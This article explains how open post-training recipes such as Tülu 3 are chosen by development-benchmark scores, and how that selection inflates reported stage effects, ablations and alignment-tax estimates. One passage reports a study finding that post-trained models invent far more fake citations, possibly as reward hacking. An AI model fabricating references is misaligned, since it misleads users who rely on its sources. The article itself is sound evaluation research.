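# Overfitting recipe decisions to development benchmarks in open language-model post-training

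## How open post-training recipes are built and judged

Post-training follows pretraining and turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers choose which datasets to mix, which algorithms to run, with what settings and in what order, and which saved copy of the model to keep. Together these choices make up the recipe. Developers usually settle them by training several candidates and comparing their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Many then report scores on those same benchmarks as evidence of how much the recipe, or one step of it, improved the model. Because the developers kept whatever happened to score well on those particular tests, the recipe can overfit to them, meaning that the reported improvement exceeds the real improvement in the skills the tests are meant to measure.

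Studying the problem requires access to a project's intermediate models, so most of the evidence comes from open projects. The central case is Tülu 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and released in November 2024. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) documented the recipe in unusual detail in *Tülu 3* and held out a second set of benchmarks to check their own decisions. The models are old now, but the way the team developed them is still common.

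### The training stages

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) uses a single prompt, "The president of the united states in 2006 was", to show what post-training changes. The largest Llama 3.1 base model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3, built on the same base model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

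The first stage is supervised finetuning (SFT), in which the model trains on prompts paired with good answers and learns to predict each answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Tülu 3's SFT set held 939,344 prompts, with answers from people or from strong models such as GPT-4o. The model learns most of the format of a chat assistant at this stage, along with a good deal of basic skill.

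Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of answers. For each prompt, the Tülu 3 team collected answers from four models and had GPT-4o rate them from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The team used the answer with the highest mean rating as the preferred one and a random lower-rated answer as the rejected one. They then applied Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which adjusts the model to raise the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's above its value at the start of the stage.

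In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) the model writes its own answers and a program checks them. Tülu 3 used about 30,000 prompts for this, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions whose fulfilment a program can test. A correct answer earned a reward of 10 and a wrong one earned nothing. Training maximises the expected value of

v(x, y) − β · KL

where v(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, KL measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point, and β sets the price of drifting.

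Recipes have grown since then. Lambert describes 2026 pipelines in which developers train a set of specialist models, nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for Nemotron 3 Ultra, and then distil them into one. He adds that laboratories are far from unanimous about this approach. Each specialist has its own data and settings, so if anything, developers now have more decisions to settle by benchmark score.

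### What an open project releases

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. For Tülu 3, Ai2 published the checkpoints after SFT and DPO and the final checkpoint after RLVR, each at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (8B, 70B and 405B). It also released the training data, training code, evaluation code and a tool for finding benchmark questions in training data. Lambert and colleagues noted at the time that none of the top 50 models on ChatBotArena, a public ranking by user votes, had publicly available post-training data.

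*BODHI* (2026) notes that popular vendors still do not release their intermediate post-training checkpoints, so its researchers trained most of their own. Outsiders can rerun an open pipeline in full. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) repeated the post-training of OLMo 2, another Ai2 model, with the institute's own scripts. The only code changes were to keep the intermediate checkpoints and replace a timestamp in a directory name.

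### Development and held-out suites

Developers look at scores on a development suite of benchmarks while choosing a recipe. Scores on a held-out suite play no part in that choice. Tülu 3 has twelve benchmarks in its development suite and seven in its held-out suite, which the team calls the unseen suite. Both suites cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction following, but only the development suite covers safety.

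Machine-learning researchers have long split their data similarly, into a validation set for making choices and a test set for the final measurement. But those two sets usually come from one pool of examples, whereas Tülu 3's development and held-out suites contain different benchmarks. A smaller gain on the held-out suite can therefore come from overfitting, a harder test, or an unfamiliar format.

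Eight benchmarks recur in what follows.

| Benchmark | Contents | Place in Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition problems in algebra, calculus and other fields | Development |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | Development |
| IFEval | Prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as "exactly 3 paragraphs" | Development |
| GPQA | Very hard multiple-choice questions by experts in biology, physics and chemistry | Unseen |
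| AGIEval | Multiple-choice questions from exams such as the SAT and LSAT (English part) | Unseen |
| DeepMind Mathematics | Mathematics and algebra questions in 56 categories | Unseen |
| BigCodeBench | Programming tasks; Tülu 3 uses the 148 in the hard subset | Unseen |
| AIME | Problems from a yearly American mathematics contest for school students | Neither |

Lambert places MATH and GSM8K in an earlier period of evaluation and describes AIME as typical of the current one, which focuses on reasoning and tool use. He writes that closed laboratories do not disclose which evaluations their developers keep independent, so outsiders cannot tell development scores from held-out ones.

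### The development loop

Developers usually improve a recipe by repeating a cycle that practitioners call hillclimbing. They find a skill on which the model lags, gather or generate data for it, train, score the result on the development suite, and keep the change if the score goes up.

Tülu 3's SFT mixture illustrates the loop. The team started from Llama 3.1 trained on the data from its previous project, Tülu 2, and identified the skills on which this model trailed the best models of the time. It collected public datasets and wrote synthetic ones for each of these skills. It then trained separate models for each skill and kept the mixture that scored best on that skill, ignoring all other benchmarks. The score of a model trained only for mathematics, for example, is a rough upper bound on the mathematics score achievable with the available data, and the team used that bound as the target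 for the general model.

The team next merged the skill-specific mixtures into one preview mixture, then revised it. Three intermediate versions added datasets to raise scores. Two more resulted from successive rounds of removing benchmark questions from the mixture, which lowered performance slightly. At 8B, the Tülu 2 data gave an average of 48.3 on the development suite, with 14.0 on MATH and 42.3 on IFEval. The final mixture raised these to 60.1, 31.5 and 72.8.

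Lambert and colleagues chose their preference data the same way. They list fourteen of the mixtures they tried, with averages from 60.54 to 62.27, and say they chose the final ones to maximise the development average while also doing well on targeted skills. Synthetic preference data for mathematics and for coding did not raise the scores it targeted and slightly lowered the average, so the team left it out. A similar set for instruction following raised the IFEval score and went into the final 8B mixture. The team also used development scores to choose which checkpoint to keep from the RLVR stage.

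All of this takes a lot of compute, and measurements that need less would help if they were reliable. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) studies midtraining, a phase between pretraining and post-training. The team tracked several quick measurements on the base model, which improved with midtraining but did not follow the post-training results closely enough to guide recipe decisions. They relied instead on SFT runs at two lengths, 33 billion tokens for a quick reading and 100 billion for their main claims.

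### Reading stage effects and ablations

A stage effect is the change in a score from the checkpoint before a stage to the checkpoint after it. Anyone with both checkpoints can measure it by scoring them under the same conditions. The scores that Lambert and colleagues report for Tülu 3 8B give the following effects, where HumanEval tests the writing of short Python functions and the safety score is an average over six tests.

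| Development score | SFT | DPO | Final | Effect of DPO | Effect of RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | +10.5 | +1.7 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | +8.1 | +3.3 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | +8.3 | +1.3 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | −2.3 | 0.0 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | −5.9 | −1.7 |
| Average of all twelve | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | +4.1 | +0.4 |

The stage effects in such a table are specific to the recipe and model size, so they don't show how DPO or RLVR performs in general. On MATH, the DPO stage added 8.6 points at 70B but lowered the score by 3.5 at 405B. RLVR then added 0.7 points at 70B and 7.4 at 405B, where the team trained on MATH problems alone. The gain from RLVR also depended on the starting checkpoint. *Tülu 3*, Ai2's own summary of the project, reports that RLVR produced bigger gains when it started from the SFT checkpoint, although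 the best final models came from running DPO first.

Scoring conditions can also change results as much as a training stage does. When the Tülu 3 team replaced a strict rule for finding the answer in a model's MATH output with a more flexible one, reported scores sometimes rose by up to 10 points, about as much as the whole DPO stage added at 8B. Lambert and colleagues also report two averages for the same 8B SFT checkpoint, 60.6 and 60.1. The gap comes entirely from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and BigBenchHard, a set of reasoning tasks, and it is larger than the average effect of RLVR at this size, which was 0.4 points. Careful comparisons therefore score both checkpoints under the same conditions, as *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) does when it subtracts SFT scores from RL scores on 35 benchmarks.

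In an ablation, researchers remove or change one component of a recipe, retrain the model, and compare it with the model trained on the full recipe. Released checkpoints supply the full-recipe model, and open data and code let outsiders train the ablated one. Tülu 3 reports several ablations of its final SFT mixture. Removing the mathematics data lowered GSM8K from 76.2 to 64.1 and MATH from 31.5 to 23.5. Removing the synthetic datasets written for particular skills lowered IFEval from 72.8 to 53.6. An ablation is better evidence of cause than a stage effect because it changes only one component, while a stage effect combines new data, a new algorithm and additional training.

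Developers use these numbers to see where more data and compute would help, and researchers who study model behaviour use them to find out when a trait appears. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) measured invented references in base, SFT, preference-tuned and reinforcement-tuned checkpoints and found that the rate rose from 4.8 percent to 56.7 percent with post-training. He notes that showing that the reward causes the fabrication would require changing the reward during training. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of how models cooperate, compares 21 released checkpoints, three from each of seven model families. The last checkpoint comes from DPO in some families and from reinforcement learning in others, so "the effect of alignment" in that study covers several different treatments.

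Another use is to estimate an alignment tax, the capability a model loses when it is trained to be helpful, harmless or compliant. The concern goes back at least to InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model. Its developers saw performance fall on public language benchmarks and mixed pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning to counter this. Tülu 3's safety ablation is a small example of such an estimate. Removing the safety data lowered the safety score from 93.1 to 74.7 and raised MATH by 1.1 points and GSM8K by 0.7, while HumanEval fell by 1.7. These figures put the tax close to zero, and Lambert and colleagues call the safety data "generally orthogonal" to the rest. But the team had also used the same benchmarks to tune the mixture for gains on one skill without much loss on others, so the low tax measured there is partly a result of that selection.

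### Three problems that often go under one name

People often say that a model "trained on the test" when they mean one of three rather different things.

Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions, or close variants of them, in the training data. A model trained on a question may recall the answer without being able to solve similar questions. Developers can remove contamination by finding the overlapping text and deleting it. The Tülu 3 team found problems from the MATH benchmark in NuminaMath-TIR, a public mathematics dataset, and removed 11.3 percent of the dataset.

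Developers can also tailor training data to a benchmark's format without copying any test questions. In the RLVR stage, the Tülu 3 team began each GSM8K training prompt with the same eight worked examples used in the test prompts. This is not contamination, because GSM8K has an official training split. But Lambert remarks that improving a score with problems from the benchmark's own distribution is very different from improving it with general mathematics data. The gain may hold on new GSM8K questions but not carry over to another mathematics test.

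Choosing among candidates by benchmark score can overstate the winner's ability even when the training data contains nothing unusual. Suppose a team trains ten models on clean, general data and keeps the one with the highest MATH score. Part of that model's lead is probably luck, which a fresh measurement would not reproduce, and part may be an advantage specific to MATH. Deleting training text cannot correct for this, because no particular text caused it. The release may not reveal the problem either, since a recipe picked from two candidates can have exactly the same data, code and weights as one picked from two hundred.

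## Why choosing a recipe by its score overstates stage effects

When a team trains ten versions of a DPO stage and keeps the one with the highest MATH score, that version's lead comes from a mix of better mathematical ability, luck, and a good fit to MATH in particular. The more of the lead that comes from luck and fit to MATH, the more the score overstates the improvement.

### Three parts of a development gain

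Take the average of the ten versions as the baseline and write each version's lead over it as a sum:

development gain = general gain + benchmark-specific gain + noise

The general gain is an improvement in the skill itself, so it appears on every test of that skill. The benchmark-specific gain is repeatable but appears on only one benchmark. Noise is the part of the score that would change if the team trained and scored the same version again, for example because the training data was in a different random order.

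Assume that the three parts vary independently from one candidate to the next, each following a normal distribution, with variances t², b² and s². The development gain then has the standard deviation

σ = √(t² + b² + s²)

On average, the best of n independent candidates scores c(n) · σ above the mean, where c(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. c(n) is about 0.85 for three candidates, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

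The winner's lead divides among the three parts in proportion to their variances. A part that varies widely between candidates causes most of the differences in their scores, including the difference that made one of them the winner. The general gain therefore supplies only the share t²/(t² + b² + s²) of the lead, and a different test of the same skill would show on average

c(n) · t²/σ

For example, let t = 0.5, b = 0.5 and s = 1.0, all in benchmark points, with ten candidates. The variances 0.25, 0.25 and 1.00 add up to 1.5, so σ is 1.22, and the best candidate leads by 1.54 × 1.22, or about 1.9 points. Two thirds of that lead is noise that will not recur, so a fresh run of the same recipe would lead by about 0.6 points on the same benchmark. Half of the remaining lead is specific to that benchmark, so the recipe would lead by about 0.3 points on a different one.

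| Candidates | c(n) | Lead on the development score | Lead on a fresh run, same benchmark | Lead on a different benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

The values of t, b and s are illustrative, but the pattern holds for any others. A longer search finds better recipes, and choosing by score beats choosing at random, but the overstatement grows along with the real gain.

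The drop from 1.9 to 0.6 points is selection bias, the amount by which a candidate's score exceeds its expected score on a fresh measurement because developers chose it for that score. The further drop from 0.6 to 0.3 is the benchmark-specific gain, which rerunning the same benchmark would not reveal. The transfer ratio is the gain on a held-out benchmark divided by the gain on the development benchmark for the same skill, or about one sixth here.

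A fresh run here means retraining. When luck in training raises the winning checkpoint's score, anyone who downloads that checkpoint keeps the gain because they get the same weights. But the gain is not evidence about the recipe, and stage effects are usually quoted as such evidence.

Economists call the auction version of this problem the winner's curse, because the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value. In *Winner's Curse?*, Sculley, Snoek and colleagues (2018) borrowed the phrase for machine-learning research. They listed examples of weak evaluation and recommended that researchers keep a time-stamped record of their results throughout a project, as experimental scientists in other fields do. Readers could then look up n in that record.

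Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to post-training recipes in *The Free-Recipe Limit*. They prove that if m recipes are equally good, the gap between the best and worst observed scores still grows with m, roughly as 2σ√(2 log m) when m is large, and an independent repeat of the search picks the same winner with probability 1/m. In their own experiments on six pairs of mathematical skills, the largest effect of training order was 6.2 points on the summed accuracy of the two skills, which passed their threshold for a detectable difference with three seeds. Two repeats of that experiment gave +1.0 and −1.5 points.

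### Where the assumptions fail

Developers who hillclimb start each new candidate from the last change they kept, rather than drawing ten independent candidates and picking one. If the changes do nothing, the result is the same either way, because the current recipe always holds the highest score so far. After nine useless changes, the team has the best of ten noisy scores and a history in which every accepted change looks like progress. When some changes work, later candidates build on earlier ones and the formula is only a rough guide. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in searches that reuse the same benchmark questions while tuning prompts and programs.

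Real candidates also resemble one another, since they share a base model and most of their data. Anything common to all of them moves every score equally and can't affect which one wins. If the scores of any two candidates have correlation ρ, the expected lead becomes

c(n) · σ · √(1 − ρ)

so a correlation of 0.75 would halve the 1.9 points in the example. But a smaller lead is not necessarily a more reliable one. Close variants of a recipe tend to have similar skill and separate luck. Suppose the general and benchmark-specific gains each have a correlation of 0.8 across candidates while the noise stays independent. The variances that distinguish the candidates are then 0.05, 0.05 and 1.00. The best of ten still leads by 1.6 points on the development score, but by only 0.15 on a fresh run and 0.07 on a different benchmark. A fine sweep over nearly identical settings can therefore produce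 a respectable lead that is almost entirely luck.

Averaging over several benchmarks reduces the overstatement. If twelve benchmarks measured one general skill, and both the noise and the benchmark-specific gains were independent across them, averaging would divide b² and s² by twelve. The best of ten candidates would then lead by 0.9 points on the development average, of which 0.65 would carry over. Averaging helps less in actual suites, because their benchmarks test different skills and a lucky training run may raise several scores at once. Developers who choose a recipe by the average and then report its gain on a single benchmark also overstate the gain less, because that benchmark had little effect on the choice, unless they pick the benchmark with the largest gain.

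Assuming a normal distribution matters less than assuming that all candidates have equal noise. If some candidates have noisier scores than others, they are chosen more often than their true performance warrants, and their leads shrink more on a fresh run.

### Overfitting in small classifiers

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, measured these effects on classifiers small enough to train thousands of times. They drew 1,000 training sets of 64 examples each from a known distribution, so they could estimate each classifier's true error. For each set, they adjusted the classifier's hyperparameters, the settings that training does not learn, in steps that lowered its cross-validation error. Cross-validation estimates a model's error by repeatedly leaving out part of the training data and testing on it. On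 average, the cross-validation error fell at every step, while the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose.

The best-of-n formula cannot produce that rise, because it assumes every additional candidate has the same expected skill. A step-by-step search can move towards settings that fit the quirks of the sample and are worse everywhere else, so the formula, if anything, underestimates the harm from long searches.

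More adjustable settings made the problem worse. Cawley and Talbot compared two versions of a classifier on thirteen standard datasets. The simple version used one scale for all input features, and the flexible version used a separate scale for each. The flexible version can reproduce the simple one exactly, so with perfect selection it would never do worse. It had a better selection score on eleven of the datasets but a higher test error on ten. On the heart dataset, its test error was 22.8 percent, compared with 16.7 percent for the simple version. A data mixture with twenty adjustable proportions likewise offers more room to overfit the selection score than a mixture with two.

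They also tested a practice similar to reporting results on the development suite, in which researchers tune hyperparameters once on all the available data and only then split the data to estimate the error. Even with just two hyperparameters, this underestimated the error on all thirteen datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. In many cases the bias was about as large as the typical difference between competing algorithms.

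These classifiers are trained by solving a system of equations, so retraining one on the same data gives the same score, but its performance doesn't carry over to new examples. Most of what Cawley and Talbot measured therefore belongs to the benchmark-specific gain in the three-part sum. A finite set of questions is enough to cause this gain, even though nobody tailored anything to a benchmark.

### How selection changes a stage effect

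The error in a stage effect depends on which of its two scores the team selected. Here, the error is the reported effect minus the average effect that other tests of the same skill would show. The example values stay the same, and before selection, a stage produces no benchmark-specific gain on average.

Take a team that starts from a fixed SFT checkpoint and tunes only the DPO stage. It reports the score of the best DPO run minus the score of the SFT checkpoint. Selection raised only the DPO score, so the error is

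+ c(n) · (b² + s²)/σ

or about +1.6 points with ten candidates. If the average DPO run did nothing for the skill, the team would report a gain of 1.9 points where other tests would show 0.3. The same thing happens when a team tries many RLVR checkpoints on top of one DPO model.

Now suppose that the team picks the best of ten SFT runs by development score and then trains a single DPO run from it. The SFT score includes luck that the DPO run's score will not repeat. Some of the SFT checkpoint's benchmark-specific advantage may disappear in DPO training too. If a share r of it survives, the error in the DPO effect is

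− c(n) · (s² + (1 − r) · b²)/σ

The error in the measured DPO effect is −1.3 points if all of the SFT checkpoint's advantage from lucky training survives DPO, and −1.6 if none does. A DPO stage that really adds one point would therefore appear to do slight harm. Rescoring the SFT checkpoint reduces this error but does not remove it, because the advantage from lucky training may still be lost during DPO.

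A well-tuned earlier stage can also shrink the next stage's gain by leaving less room for improvement. Ai2's finding that RLVR added more from the SFT checkpoint than from the DPO checkpoint may reflect this kind of overlap. Development scores alone can't separate this overlap from the statistical effect of choosing a recipe by its score.

When a team tunes both stages equally, both scores are too high, but the errors partly cancel. The difference between the scores may be about right if they have similar spread, which equal tuning doesn't guarantee. Cawley and Talbot examined a shortcut then common in machine learning, in which researchers tuned on five splits of a dataset and used the median settings for all of its splits. On the heart dataset, the shortcut lowered the apparent error of one type of classifier by 1.0 points and of another by 0.3. The bias differed significantly between the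 two on five of the thirteen datasets. When Cawley and Talbot deliberately made one classifier's selection criterion noisier, the shortcut understated that classifier's error more. Between two equally tuned training stages, the effect of the one with noisier scores would likewise be overstated more.

Ablations raise a different problem. A team typically tunes the full recipe over many runs, then removes one component and trains the ablated recipe once with the same settings. The reported value of the component is the tuned score minus the untuned score. What the team wants to know is how the two recipes would compare after equal tuning. If the ablated recipe keeps a share r of the real benefit of the tuned settings, the error is

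+ c(n) · (s² + (1 − r) · (t² + b²))/σ

which comes to +1.3 points when it keeps all of the benefit and +1.9 when it keeps none. The t² term appears because some of the full recipe's real advantage came from tuning, and the ablated recipe could have had that too. The sign always favours the full recipe. A component that costs one point of skill could therefore look useful in an ablation, and the team would have no reason to drop it.

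In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) describe the general pattern of researchers crediting a new component with gains that came from hyperparameter tuning. *Trustworthy Model Evaluation on a Budget* reproduces this pattern in a simulated ablation study on existing neural architecture search results, and finds that errors in an ablation's setup can lead researchers to credit the wrong component.

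Selection can also hide an alignment tax. Suppose that safety training with an average data mixture costs τ points of general skill, and that the team tries n mixtures and keeps the one with the smallest loss on its development benchmarks. On average it will report a change of

−τ + c(n) · σ

while other tests of the skill will show

−τ + c(n) · t²/σ

With τ = 1.5 and ten mixtures, the team reports a gain of 0.4 points, while other tests show a loss of 1.2. The reported effect is 1.6 points too high, the same error as in the tuned DPO stage, but here the error causes the team to report a loss as a gain.

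Teams usually adjust mixtures as well as choosing among them. When the MATH score drops, they add mathematics data until it recovers. If only a share h of that recovery carries over to other mathematics tests, the MATH score shows no loss, but scores on the other tests still change by −(1 − h) · τ, where τ is the tax. With h at one third, a tax of 1.5 points would leave a loss of one point on those tests. This process does not repair losses in skills that no development benchmark covers. The near-zero tax in Tülu 3's safety ablation may still be correct, but tests that were used to choose or adjust the mixture are the least likely to show a tax.

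### Unequal tuning budgets

Suppose two recipes are equally good and have the same spread of scores, but the team tries n versions of one and m versions of the other. The better-tuned recipe will appear to win by

(c(n) − c(m)) · σ

In the example, the gap is 1.3 points for 50 versions against 5. A held-out benchmark removes most of it but leaves (c(n) − c(m)) · t²/σ, about 0.2 points, because the longer search found better settings. The two models really differ by this amount, but the difference comes from the effort spent on them, not from the recipes.

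Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, a paper that others cite under the name of its co-author Jesse Dodge, showed how often such differences change a conclusion. They estimated the expected best validation score after n trials directly from the scores of the trials that a researcher has already run, without assuming a normal distribution. Their formula is

Σ v · (P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ)

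where the sum runs over the observed scores v and P is the fraction of trials at or below, or strictly below, each score. The bracket is the probability that the best of n random trials scores exactly v.

In one experiment, logistic regression and a small neural network each had 50 random trials on a sentiment-classification task. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of up to about ten trials, and the neural network did better with larger budgets. Another experiment revisited a published finding that freezing a set of pretrained word representations works better than finetuning them. Freezing did better with between about six hours and one day of tuning, but finetuning did better with ten days.

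In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) later showed that the estimate is biased and tends to be too low, and they derived an unbiased alternative. The bias arises because the original formula in effect draws trials with replacement, so 50 draws from 50 trials miss the best trial more than a third of the time. The correction changes the estimated curves but does not affect the argument about budgets.

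Card and colleagues drew an asymmetric rule from their results. If a lightly tuned model beats a heavily tuned one, the conclusion stands, because more tuning would only widen its lead. If the heavily tuned model wins, the difference could come from the model, the tuning or both. They treat an ablated model as a separate model that needs its own tuning. By that standard, the usual ablation of a post-training recipe is ambiguous, because the full recipe wins but has also been tuned more. An ablated recipe that beats the full one despite less tuning provides much stronger evidence.

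Applying the rule requires knowing the budgets, which researchers rarely reported at the time. Card and colleagues checked a random sample of 50 papers from EMNLP 2018, a large conference on language processing. They found that 74 percent reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10 percent reported the number of trials and 8 percent reported the range of settings searched.

A comparison can still be unfair when each method gets the same number of trials, because the result also depends on which hyperparameter values are tried. *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (Cooper, Lu and colleagues, 2021) reproduced a well-known result in which an image classifier trained with the plain optimizer SGD beat one trained with Adam, a more elaborate optimizer. The original search had tuned Adam's learning rate and left its other settings at their defaults. When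 Cooper and colleagues tuned one more of those settings, Adam's disadvantage disappeared. The original difference had looked statistically reliable, but a significance test compares only the runs that researchers chose to make.

Cooper and colleagues call a procedure deceptive if, within a given time budget, one choice of search could lead a researcher to a conclusion and another to its opposite. Their defence is to run a large random search, divide the trials into groups and draw a conclusion only if every group supports it. They prove that this works if the allowed search distributions differ by no more than a set limit. In practice they used a looser version, which takes 10,000 random subsamples of the trials and requires a set fraction of them to agree. About 79 percent of the subsamples went against the claim that SGD beats Adam, so a researcher who requires 75 percent agreement would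 reject the claim, and one who requires 80 percent would conclude nothing. The defence protects against contradictory conclusions, but they do not claim that it guarantees a true one.

The best-of-n formula treats candidates as random draws from a distribution with a known spread. Cooper and colleagues argue that nobody chooses a search space at random, so no natural distribution describes the choice. The same applies to data mixtures designed by hand. The formula therefore gives only the direction and rough size of the error, and a team that wants an exact correction has to measure again.

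### When large effects survive selection

A defender of current practice can argue that selection bias amounts to a point or two, while post-training often adds ten, and the formula supports much of this argument. The expected lead from selection is c(n) · σ, and c(n) grows very slowly, from 1.54 for ten candidates to 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. If candidates have a spread of one point, even a thousand tries would not produce an average lead of four. Dividing an effect by c(n) gives the spread at which selection alone would be expected to produce it.

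Removing the mathematics data from Tülu 3's SFT mixture lowered GSM8K by 12.1 points. If the full recipe had been chosen as the best of a hundred candidates, selection could explain that drop only if the candidates' GSM8K scores had a standard deviation of almost five points for reasons other than the mathematics data, which is hard to believe. RLVR's average effect at 8B was 0.4 points. Choosing the best of ten candidates could produce an effect that size if their scores had a standard deviation of 0.26 points, which is very plausible.

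The preference-tuning stage falls in between. The fourteen preference mixtures that Lambert and colleagues list for Tülu 3 have development averages spanning 1.7 points. For a symmetric distribution, half that range, about 0.9 points, is a rough estimate of c(n) · σ. Choosing among those mixtures could therefore explain at most around a fifth of the 4.1 points that DPO added to the average at 8B, and less if some of the mixtures really were better. The team also made other choices by development score, so the total overstatement could exceed 0.9 points. Still, most of the DPO effect on this suite would probably reappear in a fresh run.

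In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that small models rank datasets more reliably on benchmarks with a higher ratio of spread to noise. They used small models to rank 25 pretraining datasets and checked whether models with a billion parameters ranked them the same way. For each benchmark, they divided the widest gap between any two models by the variation among the last few checkpoints of a training run, after scaling both by the average score. This ratio explained about 63 percent of the variation between benchmarks in how often the small models ranked a pair of datasets correctly. Neither the gap nor the checkpoint variation was a good predictor alone. The study supports the claim that large differences repeat, but it covers only pretraining and compares rankings on the same benchmark, so it does not test whether those differences carry over to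 another benchmark.

A large effect can also repeat on a fresh run without carrying over to other benchmarks. Two hypothetical searches, again with noise of s = 1.0 and ten candidates each, illustrate this. The candidates in the first differ mainly in general skill (t = 4, b = 0.5), and those in the second differ mainly in how well they suit the development benchmark (t = 0.5, b = 4). Both winners lead by 6.4 points on the development score and by 6.0 on a fresh run, so rerunning the development benchmark, however many times, would not distinguish them. On a different benchmark, the first winner leads by 5.9 points and the second by 0.1.

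## Picking the best seed, learning rate or checkpoint

Every training run uses a random seed, a number that determines random details such as the order of the training examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed follow the same recipe, so any gap between their scores is noise.

### Tülu 3's seeds

Lambert and colleagues trained models on their final SFT mixture with five seeds at 8B and three at 70B, then kept the best run at each size. The first five rows below show their development averages, and the last three are calculated from those averages.

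| Seed | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 42 (default) | 59.9 | 71.8 |
| 123 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| 456 | 59.8 | 72.6 |
| 789 | 59.8 | not run |
| 1011 | 59.8 | not run |
| Mean | 59.9 | 71.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Lead of the kept run over the mean | 0.2 | 1.1 |

The choice of seed hardly mattered at 8B. At 70B the kept run scored 1.1 points above the mean. Most of the spread came from one weak run with seed 123, which had been the best seed at 8B. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the mean, with a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the true lead could be close to zero or more than two points.

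The chosen SFT seed's 1.1-point lead over an average seed may distort the measured gain from DPO. The 70B average rose 3.3 points, from 72.6 after SFT to 75.9 after DPO. (Lambert and colleagues also report an average of 76.2 for the finished 70B model, but that figure includes RLVR and a scoring of BigBenchHard that adds three points on that test.) If the lead survives DPO, a model from an average seed would also have finished 1.1 points lower, and DPO's effect is still 3.3 points. If DPO erases the lead, a model from an average seed would also have reached 75.9 after DPO, and DPO's typical effect is 4.4 points. The measured gain may therefore understate DPO's typical effect by up to a quarter. Running DPO from the other two SFT checkpoints would show which case is closer to the truth. Picking DPO settings by score would instead make DPO's gain look larger.

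Seed choice also matters for the SFT ablations, because Lambert and colleagues compare each ablated 8B model with the best of five full-recipe runs, which scored 60.1. They don't state how many times they trained each ablated model, but they report one set of scores for each, which suggests a single run. If so, the choice of seed favoured the full recipe by about 0.2 points. Removing a component lowered the average by 1.2 to 2.1 points, so seed selection can't explain those drops.

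Single benchmarks are noisier than the average of twelve. If seed noise were equal and independent across the twelve, each benchmark would have a standard deviation of about 0.45 points, and the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.6. The 12-point fall in GSM8K without the mathematics data is far larger than this noise. The rises of 1.1 points on MATH and 0.7 on GSM8K without the safety data are not, so the ablation can't distinguish a small alignment tax from none. Single runs of the same ablations at 70B would have been very hard to interpret, because with a seed standard deviation of 1.3 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.9, about as large as most of the drops at 8B.

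The seed comparison covers only SFT. For DPO, one hint of the variation between runs comes from the table of fourteen preference mixtures, where two rows mark the same components but have averages of 62.27 and 61.25. The two mixtures may differ in something the table leaves out, such as the amount of data from each source. If they are repeats, they imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 points between runs, compared with 0.5 points across all fourteen mixtures, so noise alone could account for the whole ranking.

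### Where the noise comes from

Training seeds are one source of noise among several, and each needs a different kind of repeat to measure it.

Sampling at inference is the source of noise that takes the least compute to measure. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and many evaluations draw each token at random according to those probabilities, so the same checkpoint can give different answers each time. Rerunning the evaluation shows how much the score varies. The Tülu 3 team mostly avoided this noise by using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. The differences in their seed comparison therefore come mainly from training, and measuring that variation requires retraining the model.

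A model's score also depends on the finite set of questions in the benchmark. The model would have scored somewhat differently on other questions that test the same skill. Neither rescoring nor retraining measures this variation, because both reuse the same questions.

Ai2 measured the first of these sources for Olmo 3, a later family of open models at 7B and 32B, by scoring 14 models three times each (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The standard deviation ranged from 0.16 points on PopQA, a large set of short factual questions, to 1.48 on GPQA, with only a few hundred questions. The repeats used finished models, so these figures cover sampling at inference and any randomness in the hardware and software. They exclude variation from training seeds and the choice of questions, so they are a lower limit on the noise in the measured effect of a training stage.

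The Think version of Olmo 3 7B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, scored 48.6 on GPQA after DPO and 46.2 after reinforcement learning. Each score is the mean of three evaluation runs. With a standard deviation of 1.48 points across runs, each mean has a standard error of 1.48/√3, or 0.85 points, and the difference between the means has a standard error of 1.2 points. The drop of 2.4 points is two standard errors, about the usual threshold for statistical significance.

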